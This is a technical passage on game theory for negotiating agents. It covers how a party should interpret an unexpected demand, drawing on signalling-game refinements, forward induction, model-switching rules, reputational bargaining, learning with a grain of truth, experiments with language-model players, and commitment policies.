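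Banks and Sobel's weaker condition, divinity, allows for this. As Wolitzky presents it, the receiver must give the less eager type less weight than it had under the prior, but the weight need not be zero. In the costly-bluff variant, any q above 0.2 meets the condition. A can set q at 0.26 and refuse, so divinity doesn't rule out the forecast.

Eső and Schummer (2008), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, set a different condition. A deviation is credible only if there is one set of types that would gain from it whatever the receiver believed about that set, and no other type would gain. The demand for 80 doesn't meet this condition. If A believed that only bound rivals made it, A would accept, and free rivals would gain too. If A believed that either type might have made it, A could refuse, and neither type would gain.

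### When rivals know how A will interpret the demand

Suppose A follows D1 in the costly-bluff variant, and rivals find out. A accepts every demand for 80, so both free and bound rivals now make it. The demand leaves q at the prior of 0.2, so A should refuse it.

Joseph Stiglitz raised this kind of objection while Cho and Kreps were developing their criterion. They reported it in their 1987 paper and admitted there that the criterion was "not completely intuitive". Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, explains the objection with a version of Michael Spence's job-market model. Some workers have a productivity of 1 and others 2. Education doesn't raise productivity, and each unit costs a low-productivity worker 1 and a high-productivity worker 0.5. Employers pay what they expect a worker to be worth.

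If one worker in ten has low productivity and nobody studies, everybody earns 1.9. If a worker then gets 0.15 units of education, an employer would pay at most 2, which would leave a low-productivity worker with 1.85 and a high-productivity worker with 1.925. Only a high-productivity worker could gain, so the intuitive criterion requires the employer to pay 2, and the equilibrium without education fails. The only outcome that meets the criterion is the one in which high-productivity workers distinguish themselves by getting one unit of education. They end up with 1.5 and the others with 1, so everybody is worse off than if nobody studied, and the same happens even if only one worker in a million has low productivity.

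Stiglitz argued that employers can't reinterpret the 0.15 units of education without changing anything else. If all high-productivity workers study, employers will infer that anyone who doesn't has low productivity and pay them 1. Low-productivity workers would then rather study too, so employers should pay only the average of 1.9 for 0.15 units of education. That leaves a high-productivity worker with 1.825, less than the 1.9 they started with, so they had no reason to study.

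Zeng compares whole equilibria. One equilibrium is "more persuasive" than another if it includes an action that meets two conditions. At least one type that takes the action must be strictly better off than in the other equilibrium, and any type that takes it but would have preferred the other equilibrium must want to switch once the rest have left. When one worker in ten has low productivity, both types prefer the equilibrium without education, and Zeng's test selects it. When more than half do, the test selects the equilibrium in which high-productivity workers study.

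A case with three types shows how the switching works. Workers are worth 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45. In one equilibrium, nobody studies and everybody gets 2.1. In another, the top two types acquire 1.1 units of education. The best workers then get 2.13, but the middle type gets only 1.85 and would rather that nobody studied. The middle type studies anyway because, once the best workers do, employers will pay those who don't only 1.36.

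The costly-bluff variant has a second equilibrium that avoids Stiglitz's objection. Every bound B demands 80, and so does one free B in six. Out of 30 rivals, 6 are bound and 24 are free, so A hears 10 such demands, 6 of them from bound rivals, and q is exactly 0.6. A is then indifferent between accepting and refusing, and accepts four times in seven. This gives a free B an average of 50 whether it bluffs or not, and a bound B about 59. This equilibrium is more persuasive by Zeng's test than the one in which everybody asks for 50, because a bound B gains and a free B loses nothing. A averages 40 instead of 50, which is still more than it would get by accepting every demand.

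Zeng's test doesn't always settle how the receiver should read an action. One of his examples has three equally likely types and three equilibria, each leaving out a different type. A type gets 5 in its favourite equilibrium, 4 in the next and 2 in the one that leaves it out. The equilibria form a cycle, each more persuasive than the next, so the receiver has reason to doubt any reading of an action. Zeng suggests the players may fall back on a safe equilibrium in which all three types get 2.

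Wolitzky describes two other replies to Stiglitz. Some theorists, including Clark and Fudenberg in 2021, derive the meaning of a rare action from a model of learning. Senders occasionally try every action while learning, so receivers have evidence about who takes each one. Others assume that the receiver has to pay a small cost to observe what the sender did. In Beer–Quiche, if everybody ordered quiche, the second man would not pay to look for beer, so he could not threaten to duel with anyone who ordered it. As the cost shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the one in which both types drink beer. For the same reason, an agent that pays for each check of an offer has little reason to check for a demand of 80 that nobody ever makes, so its plan to refuse such a demand would not deter anyone from making it.

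### Assuming that the rival is still rational

To apply the criteria so far, we start from an equilibrium and work out which types would leave it. Battigalli and Siniscalchi start instead from a hypothesis about the rival. A player "strongly believes" a hypothesis if the player is certain of it at the start of the game and stays certain unless the evidence contradicts it. If A strongly believes that B is rational, A gives up that belief only when no rational strategy could have produced what B did.

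Their main example is a game in which A and B each choose between two options, here called X and Y. Both players want to make the same choice, but A prefers Y and B prefers X.

| | A chooses X | A chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| B chooses X | B 3, A 1 | B 0, A 0 |
| B chooses Y | B 0, A 0 | B 1, A 3 |

Before they choose, B can leave, which gives each of them 2. Suppose everybody expects B to leave because A would insist on Y, but B stays. Choosing Y would now give B at most 1, which is less than the 2 it turned down. A rational B must therefore be planning to choose X, so A does best to choose X too, and B gets 3.

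Ben-Porath and Dekel studied a version in which B cannot leave but can publicly burn 1 unit of its own money before the two choose. The argument has four steps.

1. If B burns the unit and then chooses Y, it gets at most 0. Without burning, B can always expect at least 0.75: if A chooses X with probability a, B gets 3a from X and 1 − a from Y, and one of these is at least 0.75. So a rational B that burns the unit must intend to choose X.
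2. A works this out and chooses X after seeing B burn the unit. B can therefore be sure of 3 − 1 = 2 by burning.
3. If B doesn't burn the unit, it must expect to do at least as well as 2. Choosing Y would give it at most 1, so again it must intend to choose X.
4. A works this out as well and chooses X. B gets 3 without burning anything.

B gets its way merely because A knows that B could have burned the money. This works only if A believes that B is rational, B expects A to draw the right conclusion from seeing the money burned, and A believes that B expects this.

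Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that the argument can fail even when A strongly believes that B is rational. In the first game, suppose A starts out certain that B is rational and that B expects A to choose Y. Together these beliefs imply that B will leave, so when B stays, A has to give up at least one of them. If A still believes that B is rational, it concludes that B expects X. But if A's model contains no rational rival who expects X, A has to conclude that B is irrational. A then has no reason to expect B to choose X, and may choose Y after all. An agent's list of possible rivals can therefore determine the outcome even if nobody intended it to. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, work out what this kind of reasoning implies under every such restriction on what players can believe.

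Under the best-rationalization principle, a player credits its rival with the most sophisticated reasoning that fits the rival's moves so far. In the centipede game, A can no longer believe that B expected A to stop at move 2, but it can still believe that B is rational and was hoping A would continue. A should therefore expect B to stop at move 3, and should itself stop at move 2. B's gamble on looking mistaken, described at the end of the last section, fails against an opponent who reasons this way.

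The assumption is too weak to help much with the 80–20 demand, because either type of B could rationally ask for 80 if it thought A was likely enough to accept.

*Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* combines strong belief with caution, the requirement that players never rule out any strategy completely. Players treat strategies that fit their working hypothesis as infinitely more likely than the rest, but still give the rest a positive probability, smaller than any ordinary positive number. In the original version, a free B loses nothing if A refuses, so even a minute chance that A will accept makes asking for 80 better than asking for 50. A should then expect every free B to ask for 80. Whatever bound rivals do, q can't be above 0.2, so A refuses, and bound rivals ask for 50. Everybody still ends up with 50, but the forecast that nobody would ask for 80 was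 wrong. In the costly-bluff variant, a free B has something to lose, so caution alone doesn't decide what it does.

### Breaches of an agreement

Many surprises are breaches of an agreement. Suppose A and B agree on a plan that gives B no reason to depart from it, and B departs anyway. A can no longer believe both that B is rational and that B believed in the agreement. Catonini supposes that A keeps the first belief and drops the second. A then infers that B hoped to gain by departing, and can ask what B would have to do next to gain.

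This can make a threat believable. In one of Catonini's games, A and B agree on an outcome that gives them 3 each. If B departs from it, they play the game below, and A has said it will choose Up.

| | B chooses Left | B chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Up | A 1, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |
| A chooses Down | A 0, B 6 | A 3, B 5 |

Standard equilibrium analysis suggests that the agreement won't hold. The only equilibrium of the second game is for both players to choose at random with equal probability, which would give B 3.5 for breaking the agreement. But B gets at most 2 if A chooses Up. A rational B that breaks the agreement must therefore think that A may well choose Down, and if B is confident enough of that, it will choose Left, hoping to get 6. Up is A's best choice against Left, so A can reasonably carry out its threat to choose Up. The agreement holds because B can expect A to do so.

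The same kind of reasoning can also destroy a threat. Suppose A and B have two tasks to do. On each task, they get 2 each if both work and nothing if neither does. If only one works, that one gets 1 and the other gets 3. They agree that A will do the first task alone and B the second, so each expects a total of 4. On the first task, B works too. Under the agreement, A should still leave the second task to B. If both keep to that, B gets 2 + 1 = 3, which is one less than it would have got without the breach.

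The outcome depends on which of B's beliefs A continues to take for granted. Suppose A still assumes that B trusted A to work on the first task. Then B gave up 1 unit there, and can gain overall only by leaving the second task to A and getting 3 for it. If A reads the breach this way, it expects B to do nothing and does best to work, for 1 instead of 0. B then gets 2 + 3 = 5. B can foresee this, so it has a reason to break the agreement, and the agreement isn't credible. If A instead suspects that B had doubted whether A would turn up for the first task, A can expect B to work again and can stick to the plan.

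Catonini's model of market entry suggests that defying a threat can be hardest to punish when doing so is expensive. An established firm threatens to charge 40 if a competitor enters. If entry costs so much that it is profitable only if the established firm charges more than 48, a rational entrant must expect a high price, and will itself charge between 36 and 42. The established firm would then do best to charge at least 54, so its threat is not credible. If entry is somewhat cheaper, the entrant might plan to charge either a high or a low price. Charging 40 is a sensible response to some of those plans, so the threat can work.

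If A had warned B that it would refuse any demand above 50, a demand for 80 would show that B didn't believe the warning. B could have disbelieved it whether bound or free, so A can carry out its warning unless it has another reason to think B is bound.

### Misjudged payoffs and staged surprises

To read an action as a message, A has to know what the rival stood to gain from it. D1 is especially sensitive to this. In the costly-bluff variant, B's fallback if A refuses is 30 when B is bound and 10 when B is free. If the bound B's fallback were 11, A would still be certain that B was bound and would accept. If it were 9, the free B would be easier to tempt, and A would be certain that B was free. An agent that has to estimate its rival's fallback from, say, public accounts could easily be off by more than 2 units.

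Adding rare types makes the problem worse. Suppose one free B in a thousand can back down without losing anything. That B gains from the demand if there is any chance that A will accept, so under D1 A must attribute the demand to it, however rare it is. A then refuses, and the forecast that everybody asks for 50 holds again. Here D1 gives more weight to which type is most eager to make the demand than to how many rivals of each type exist, even though A may know those numbers.

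A rival that knows how A interprets surprises can also create them deliberately. A free B loses nothing by backing down, but it would like A to think that doing so would cost it 40. If A believes this and follows D1, it takes the demand as proof that B is bound, and accepts 20 when refusing would have given it 50. B might announce a contract with a heavy penalty for settling below 80, and hide a second contract that refunds the penalty. In Beer–Quiche, a wimp cannot exaggerate his dislike of beer, because the payoffs are part of the rules. In a real negotiation, most of what A knows about the cost of a bluff may come from B, so A needs to check that the penalty is real before it treats the demand as evidence.

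## Reading the unexpected action as proof of a wrong model

A's model ruled out the demand for 80, so the simplest explanation may be that the model is wrong. If A treats the demand as a slip, it keeps its model of B, and if it treats the demand as a message, it still trusts its account of what each type of B wants and can do. But perhaps many rivals ask for 80, and A happened to learn from ones that don't. A can replace the model after the surprise, or start with one broad enough to include such rivals.

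### Testing a model and replacing it

An investor might rely on an economic model in which a financial crisis is very unlikely. If a crisis comes, the investor would update within that model under Bayes' rule. Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, suggests that the investor may instead decide that the model was wrong to begin with. In his "hypothesis testing" rule, an agent has a list of models, a weight for how plausible it finds each one, and a threshold ε, where 0 ≤ ε < 1.

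1. Start with the model that has the largest weight, and ignore the others.
2. When news arrives, check what probability this model gave it. If the probability is above ε, keep the model and apply Bayes' rule within it.
3. If the probability is ε or less, reject the model. Multiply each model's weight by the probability that it gave the news.
4. Adopt the model with the largest product, and apply Bayes' rule within it.

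With the threshold ε at 0, the agent changes models only after an event it gave zero probability, while a higher threshold also makes it change after events it merely thought unlikely. For each possible event, the list must include at least one model that allows for it, and no two models may tie for the largest product. Ortoleva stresses the second requirement because an agent that gave every conceivable model the same weight could use ties to justify any belief.

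Suppose A has three models of B. In the first, everybody asks for 50. In the second, B is bound and asks for 80 half the time. In the third, B is free and bluffs by asking for 80 four times in ten.

| Model | Weight | Chance of a demand for 80 | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody asks for 50 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bound rival | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.556 |
| Bluffer | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.444 |

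Under Ortoleva's rule, A adopts the bound-rival model, so q is 1, refusing is worth nothing, and A accepts 20. If A instead averages the models, weighted by their shares of the total, q is 0.556. Refusing is then worth 50 × 0.444 = 22.2, so A refuses.

Picking the best model makes A's belief very sensitive to small differences. If bluffers asked for 80 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.4, A would pick the bluffer model and q would drop from 1 to 0. The averaged belief would fall only from 0.556 to 0.495. A's reply can also switch under averaging, since A would accept if bluffers made the demand less than a third of the time. But near that threshold the two replies are worth almost the same to A, so a small error lowers its payoff only slightly.

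Ortoleva mentions three reasons someone might use only one model: working out what each model predicts takes effort, people prefer simple theories, and a result by Gilboa and Samuelson shows that considering complicated theories can lead to worse predictions, because such theories fit accidents in the data. These are good reasons for an investor with hundreds of candidate models, but they seem weak for a program with three, which can compute the average with very little computation.

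### The rule in signalling games

The published version of the paper (Ortoleva, 2012) also applies the rule to the choice between equilibria. In a signalling game, the receiver starts with a model in which senders follow their equilibrium strategies. If a message arrives that this model ruled out, the receiver adopts the best of its other models of the sender and replies accordingly. The equilibrium holds only if no sender would gain by provoking that reply.

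With the three models above, the forecast that everyone asks for 50 fails this test, because A would switch to the bound-rival model and accept 80. Every B would then prefer to ask for 80, so A's new model would soon be wrong too. If A uses averaging instead, it refuses 80 and the forecast holds.

*Hypothesis testing equilibrium in signaling games* (Sun, 2016) develops the idea for signalling games in general. If the receiver changes models only after zero-probability messages, every hypothesis testing equilibrium is also a sequential equilibrium and passes the intuitive criterion, though some equilibria that pass the criterion don't meet Sun's definition. If the receiver also changes models after rare messages, the outcome may not be a sequential equilibrium. The receiver may then abandon its model after a message that some senders do send in equilibrium, and give a different reply from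 the one it had planned.

### Ordered lists and nearest beliefs

Ortoleva's rule is closely related to the two other ways of revising beliefs after a surprise that the first section described. With ordered surprises, the agent works down a fixed list of beliefs until it reaches one that allows for the evidence. With inertial updating, it adopts the nearest belief that the evidence permits.

Dominiak and colleagues prove that hypothesis testing with a threshold of 0 can reproduce any ordered list of beliefs. To do this, the agent gives each belief so much more weight than the next that only an event the earlier belief ruled out can reverse their order. But an ordered list can't reproduce every case of hypothesis testing, because in hypothesis testing the choice of model also depends on how well each model predicted the evidence.

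The difference appears if A asks B to confirm the demand for 80 in writing and B refuses. A bound rival refuses one time in ten, and a free one seven times in ten. A's first model ruled out the demand, so under Ortoleva's rule A goes back to the original weights and compares the models on everything it has seen. The product is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0025 for the bound-rival model and 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.014 for the bluffer model. A moves to the bluffer model, and q falls from 1 to 0. Bayes' rule cannot lower a belief from 1 to 0, so A violates the chain rule that defines a conditional probability system.

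If A instead had an ordered list with the bound-rival model second and the bluffer model third, it would obey the chain rule but do worse. Under the bound-rival model, B's reluctance had a one in ten chance. Because that is above zero, A would keep the model and accept. A can avoid both problems by making the second belief on its list a mixture of the two models. Then q is 0.556 after the demand and falls to 0.15 by Bayes' rule when B declines to confirm it.

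In their work on inertial updating, Dominiak and colleagues show that an agent who adopts the nearest belief can imitate any hypothesis tester, and vice versa, given a suitable measure of distance. One of their measures amounts to adding a backup belief to the main one. After any event, each belief counts in proportion to the probability it gave that event, so only the backup counts after an event to which the main belief gave zero probability. If A's backup consists of the bound-rival and bluffer models in equal parts, q is again 0.556. This is much more sensible than the 0.5 that straight-line distance gives regardless of what A knows about its rivals, but A had to supply the backup belief.

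Hypothesis testing and inertial updating share a weak axiom, Dynamic Coherence. Suppose that learning one fact would make an agent sure of a second, learning the second would make it sure of a third, and learning the third would make it sure of the first. The axiom requires the agent to have the same beliefs after learning the first fact as after learning the third, and likewise for longer circles. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, objects that this rules out almost nothing. If the agent gives every possibility some chance, the axiom restricts nothing, and anyone free to choose the models and weights can make Ortoleva's rule fit practically any pattern of beliefs. In the 80–20 demand, the rule yields a definite q only because we gave A three definite models.

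### What a change of model costs

Weinstein nevertheless thinks that agents should sometimes change models. By Bayes' rule, someone certain that a coin is fair must still give heads a probability of one-half after a hundred heads in a row. Someone who allows for a biased coin will learn from the hundred heads, but if the coin instead alternates perfectly between heads and tails, they will only become more confident that it is fair. In both cases, it would be better to give up the model.

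The drawback is that the agent's earlier and later choices may be inconsistent. Suppose A's working model gives each type of B a one in 1,000 chance of demanding 80, so Bayes' rule would leave q at 0.2 after the demand. But if B makes the demand, A rejects the model and becomes certain that B is bound. A bookmaker who knows this can offer A three bets.

| Bet | When A accepts it | A wins | A loses |
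|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before B speaks; void unless B demands 80 | 1 if B is free | 4 if B is bound |
| 2 | Before B speaks | 2.997 if B demands 80 | 0.003 if B does not |
| 3 | After B demands 80 | 1 if B is bound | 10 if B is free |

A considers the first two bets fair and the third favorable. A loses 0.003 if B doesn't demand 80, or if B demands 80 and is bound. If B demands 80 and is free, A loses about 6. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is a Dutch book.

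Weinstein proves that the guaranteed loss from such bets can't exceed the probability that the agent initially gives to a non-Bayesian change of model, multiplied by the most it stakes along any one course of events. A gives such a change a probability of 0.001, so its guaranteed loss is at most a thousandth of that stake. An agent that thinks such a change unlikely is therefore almost as safe from Dutch books as one that rules it out.

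This reassurance has two limits in a negotiation. First, Weinstein assumes that the agent gives every sequence of events a positive probability. An agent that gives B's demand for 80 zero probability sees no harm in promising anything on condition that B makes it, so it might sign a contract with a ruinous penalty clause that applies only in that case. Second, the bound covers only guaranteed losses. If A switches to the wrong model and accepts 20 from a free B, it gets 30 units less than it could have had by refusing.

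The threshold also needs to be chosen carefully. If A expects demands to be spread evenly over 200 amounts, each has a probability of 0.005, so with a threshold of 0.01, A would reject its model whatever B asked for. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. Weinstein's remedy is to control the total chance of rejecting a correct model, not just the chance of each surprise.

An agent that compares models may never settle on the right one, even with unlimited data. Ba shows in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* that a wrong model can persist against many competitors, including the correct model, and that a simple wrong model with firm initial beliefs can outlast a complicated correct one. This could easily happen to A. If it adopts the bound-rival model and accepts every demand for 80, it never finds out which rivals would have backed down.

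### Expecting stubborn rivals

An agent can instead allow for awkward rivals from the start. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study two players who must divide a surplus, each of whom may be stubborn. A stubborn player always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and rejects anything less. Ordinary players can imitate stubborn ones.

If some rivals stubbornly demand 80, the demand has a positive probability and Bayes' rule applies to it. Including such rivals also helps with the many equilibria that Rubinstein found in bargaining, where a player could deter an unexpected offer by threatening to treat it as a sign of weakness. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) explains that stubborn players are immune to such threats because they make their demands however others interpret them.

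The two players demand shares α_A and α_B that add up to more than 1. Either can concede at any moment and take the share the other hasn't demanded. They discount the future at rates r_A and r_B. Abreu and Gul prove that if both can make offers often enough, the details of the procedure don't matter and bargaining becomes a contest of waiting. An ordinary player can't plan to concede at a predictable time, because its rival would wait for that time. So each concedes at random, at a rate that makes the other indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer.

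That condition determines the rate. Suppose player i concedes at rate λ_i, so that the chance of a concession in a short time dt is λ_i dt. If player j waits for that time, it loses interest on the share 1 − α_i that it could have had at once, which costs it r_j(1 − α_i)dt. But if i concedes in the meantime, j gets α_j instead of 1 − α_i, a gain of α_i + α_j − 1. The cost equals the expected gain when

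r_j(1 − α_i) = λ_i(α_i + α_j − 1), so that λ_i = r_j(1 − α_i) / (α_i + α_j − 1).

Only ordinary players concede, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. If that probability starts at z_i, and i doesn't concede at the very beginning, it reaches 1 at time T_i = −ln(z_i)/λ_i. In equilibrium, the probabilities for both players must reach 1 at the same time. Otherwise, an ordinary player who became sure that its rival was stubborn would concede at once, and the rival, foreseeing this, would have stopped conceding shortly before. The player with the longer T_i must therefore concede at the very beginning with some probability. If it doesn't concede then, the probability that it is stubborn jumps by enough for both players to reach 1 together.

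For example, let B demand 80 and A insist on 50. Both discount at 6% a day, and each is stubborn with probability 0.2.

| Player | Demand | Rate of conceding per day | Days to certainty without an initial concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.06 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.10 | 16.1 |
| B | 80 | 0.06 × 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.04 | 40.2 |

B's large demand works against it. Since A would get only 20 by conceding, A loses little by waiting, and B needs to concede only rarely to keep A indifferent. B's refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence that it is bound. To make up for this, B has to concede immediately with a probability of 0.62. If it doesn't, A's belief that B is bound jumps from 0.2 to 0.53, then rises to 1 over the next 16 days. On average A gets about 39 and an ordinary B gets 50, no more than B would have got by accepting A's demand at once.

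A's own reputation matters just as much. If A is stubborn with probability 0.01, then A, rather than B, must concede at the start with probability 0.44. A then averages 20 and an ordinary B about 63. But if both players are equally likely to be stubborn, lowering that probability helps A. When it is one in a million, an ordinary B gives way immediately more than 99.9% of the time, because the contest would otherwise last so long that B's slower rate of conceding would decide it. As the probability approaches zero, and with enough different stubborn types, player i gets a share of r_j/(r_i + r_j), so equally patient players each get half.

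In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested this model in the laboratory and found that subjects imitated the stubborn types the experimenters had introduced.

### What a player reveals by giving way

Suppose after a week B lowers its demand to 70. No stubborn B would do this, so A learns that B is an ordinary bargainer. But B still doesn't know whether A is stubborn. Abreu and Gul show that B is now in almost the same position as if it had accepted A's demand for 50.

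Fanning and Wolitzky explain the reasoning, which goes back to Myerson. If B doesn't accept A's 50 straight away, B must think A is quite likely to give way soon. Each time A holds firm, B becomes more confident that A is stubborn. B can't keep expecting A to give way, because the probability that A is ordinary would eventually run out. When the players can make offers frequently, this takes almost no time, so B accepts nearly at once.

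A player with several negotiations under way can lose even more by revealing that it is an ordinary bargainer. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) considers a player C who bargains with two rivals, each of whom can see what happens in the other negotiation. If C concedes to one, the other learns that C isn't stubborn, and C's reputation for stubbornness starts at zero in the remaining contest. By the formula above, that reputation could never reach certainty, so C must give in. An agent that handles many visible negotiations should consider this loss before it concedes in any of them.

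These clear results depend on which stubborn types the model includes. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Sanktjohanser in which stubborn players choose their first demand and then stick to it. The choice of demand becomes a signal again, and almost any division can be an equilibrium. In a model by Kambe, nobody is stubborn at first, and each player may become bound by its demand only after making it, so A learns nothing from the demand about whether B is bound. With the 80–20 demand, q would stay at 0.2, and A should refuse. A therefore needs to know whether B's principal bound it before the talks or B bound itself by announcing the demand.

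### A grain of truth

Abreu and Gul's players know from the start which stubborn types exist. An agent that has to learn its rival's strategy from experience needs some other assurance that it hasn't left the right one out. The standard condition comes from Kalai and Lehrer (1993), and *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) recounts and builds on their work. In Kalai and Lehrer's model, players repeat a game indefinitely, start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update by Bayes' rule and always choose a best reply. Their beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if each player gives positive probability to every event that can occur under the strategies actually played. Under this condition, the players' forecasts become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

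A player can meet the condition by giving some weight to the strategy its rival is actually following. If A gives that strategy a weight of 0.05, then whatever B does, the probability A assigns to the whole sequence of moves is at least one-twentieth of its probability under the true strategy. A's forecasts therefore can't stay much worse than the true strategy's, because A's probability would eventually fall below that bound. A's original model of the 80–20 demand lacks a grain of truth if any real rival asks for 80.

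The condition is harder to meet when both sides are learning. Suppose A wants to make the same choice as B, and B wants to make a different one. If A's list contains all the simple rules that B might follow, B does best with a rule that A fails to predict, which is probably not on A's list. If A adds that rule, A's own best strategy changes, and the new one may be missing from B's list. Nachbar proved in 1997 that in many games, players can't keep a grain of truth while also choosing best replies after every possible history.

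Later work has found two ways around the result. Norman showed in 2022 that players need to predict well and reply well only along the path that play takes. Even this is impossible in some games, including the matching game above, in which each player does worse by being predictable than by choosing at random. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein constructed a set of strategies that includes every strategy a computer program could follow and the best replies of players whose beliefs range over the whole set. Their construction uses a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that real programs can only approximate. The oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction.

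### Kang's theorem and experiments

Kang applies Norman's approach to language models. Kang assumes that an agent draws one hypothesis about its rival at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and plays a best reply to that hypothesis. It would be unrealistic to assume that the agent always chooses the best reply to its beliefs as a whole, because language models produce their outputs partly at random.

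In the 80–20 demand, A would draw the bound-rival model with probability 0.556 and accept, or draw the bluffer model with probability 0.444 and refuse. Averaged over A's beliefs, choosing this way is worth 21 units, compared with 22.2 for refusing outright. Kang proves that on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the loss from drawing a single hypothesis is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. The loss disappears as the agent becomes surer of its rival's strategy.

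The main theorem concerns players who learn to predict the path of play and eventually choose nearly best replies to their beliefs. For any margin of error, their play almost surely comes within that margin of an approximate Nash equilibrium eventually and stays there for the rest of the game. The agents need no special training to play games.

To guarantee that the agents learn to predict, Kang assumes a grain of truth, which means that an agent must not give zero probability to anything that can actually occur. If agents draw their hypotheses from a finite list, the rival's true strategy must be on the list. This assumption rules out the kind of surprise that A faces. The theorem also covers only what happens in actual play, so it still holds if two agents disagree forever about what a demand for 80 would mean, as long as nobody ever makes that demand.

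Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, in five repeated games. The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contest between two firms' promotions, and a market in which a seller can cheat on quality. Two copies of the model played each game 20 times, for at least 200 rounds. Kang compared three procedures. In the first, the model chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the other player's next move and then acted. In the third, it inferred the other player's strategy from a list, then simulated several plans of its own and picked the best.

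Scores measure how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched an equilibrium or one pattern of cooperation that the prompt described. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the pattern was to cooperate, punish exploitation for three rounds and then forgive. In a harder version, the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy results.

| Procedure | Any equilibrium, payoffs known | Described pattern, payoffs known | Described pattern, payoffs unknown |
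|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict the next move, then act | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Infer the strategy, then plan | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The second and third columns show that predicting one move ahead isn't enough to sustain cooperation that depends on later punishment and forgiveness. But the prompt also told the agents to expect the described pattern from the other player. The experiment shows that an agent using the third procedure can carry out a long plan when the right hypothesis is on its list and it has a strong hint about which one is right.

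The theorem doesn't show what would happen if the right hypothesis were missing. The lists for which Kang verifies its conditions contain strategies that never act at random, so a single unexpected move eliminates a hypothesis. A rival whose strategy isn't on the list could soon eliminate them all, and Bayes' rule would again give no answer. A language model asked to pick from the list would presumably still name some strategy, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a good guess. The matches were between copies that used the same procedure, so they didn't test this case.

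### How much room a prior can leave

In principle, an agent could avoid zero-probability events by giving weight to every pattern in advance. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in 1964, which covers every theory a computer could run and favors simpler ones. Weinstein points out that no program can compute this prior.

With a prior that broad, A would also learn some things slowly. The weights have to add up to 1, so most theories get very little. Suppose A gives a weight of one in a billion to B's actual strategy, and each of B's moves is twice as likely under that strategy as under A's other models. A would have to see about 30 moves before it gave the true strategy as much weight as all the others combined. That may be acceptable in a long relationship, but the 80–20 demand is a single move, and A has to answer it with roughly the weights it started with.

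A could add a simple catch-all to its three models, called "something else", with a weight of about 0.01 and equal probabilities for all 51 whole-number demands from 50 to 100. This makes almost no difference for a demand of 80, because the catch-all's product is about 0.0002, against 0.045 for the bound-rival and bluffer models together. If B demands 73, which none of the other models allows, the catch-all gets all the weight. A then no longer has to divide by zero, and it knows that its other models have failed. It still has no value for q, because it never specified whether a rival of the "something else" kind can back down.

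The bond that B might deposit with a third party is harder to cover, because it isn't a demand and A didn't anticipate it. A program can reserve some probability for inputs that fit none of its categories, and it can recognise such an input when one arrives. But it can't work out in advance how likely a bound B is, compared with a free one, to do something the program didn't anticipate, so at most it can prepare a reply.

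## Fixing the response before the rival acts

By preparing its reply in advance, A can also influence what B does. If an agent yields whenever it concludes that its rival is bound, rivals have a reason to bind themselves before the talks, or to pretend they have. A can remove that reason by deciding beforehand to refuse to yield, and letting rivals know.

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is the classic account of how a bargainer can gain by giving up some of its freedom. Suppose a house buyer bets a large sum with a third party that they won't pay more than a certain price. The seller must then accept that price or lose the sale. A side that receives demands can gain in the same way by committing to refuse high ones.

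### Choosing a policy

Suppose a share r of rivals learn A's policy and adapt to it, while the rest demand 80 regardless, like the stubborn types in the last section. If A always refuses, the adapting rivals ask for 50 and the others get no deal, so A averages 50r. If A always accepts, everybody demands 80 and A gets 20. Refusing is better when 50r is more than 20, that is, when r exceeds 0.4. (If some of the others would back down after a refusal, refusing does better still.)

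A can also commit to accepting a demand for 80 at random, say 60% of the time. A rival that binds itself to 80 can then expect only 48, so rivals that adapt to A's policy still ask for 50. A gets 50 from them and an average of 12 from rivals that demand 80 regardless.

| Share of rivals that adapt (r) | Always refuse | Accept 60% of the time | Always accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 15.8 | 20 |
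| 0.3 | 15 | 23.4 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 35 | 38.6 | 20 |

The random policy does better than refusing outright, but rivals must be able to check that A really follows those odds.

Always refusing a demand for 80 is A's best policy in advance, but it gives A the worse result once a rival makes that demand. If A always refuses, adapting rivals never demand 80, so the demand must come from a rival that would have made it whatever A's policy was. A would get 20 by accepting and nothing by refusing. If A makes an exception here, though, and rivals can foresee it, they will all demand 80. With r at 0.7, A's average then falls from 35 to 20.

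### Commitment races

A's policy influences only rivals that learn about it before they choose a demand. B therefore has a reason to bind itself to 80 before it learns A's policy, and A has a reason to fix its policy before it learns B's demand. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who choose purely by expected consequences can get caught in such races to commit first. He calls these agents bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves.

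His simplest illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to throw out their steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

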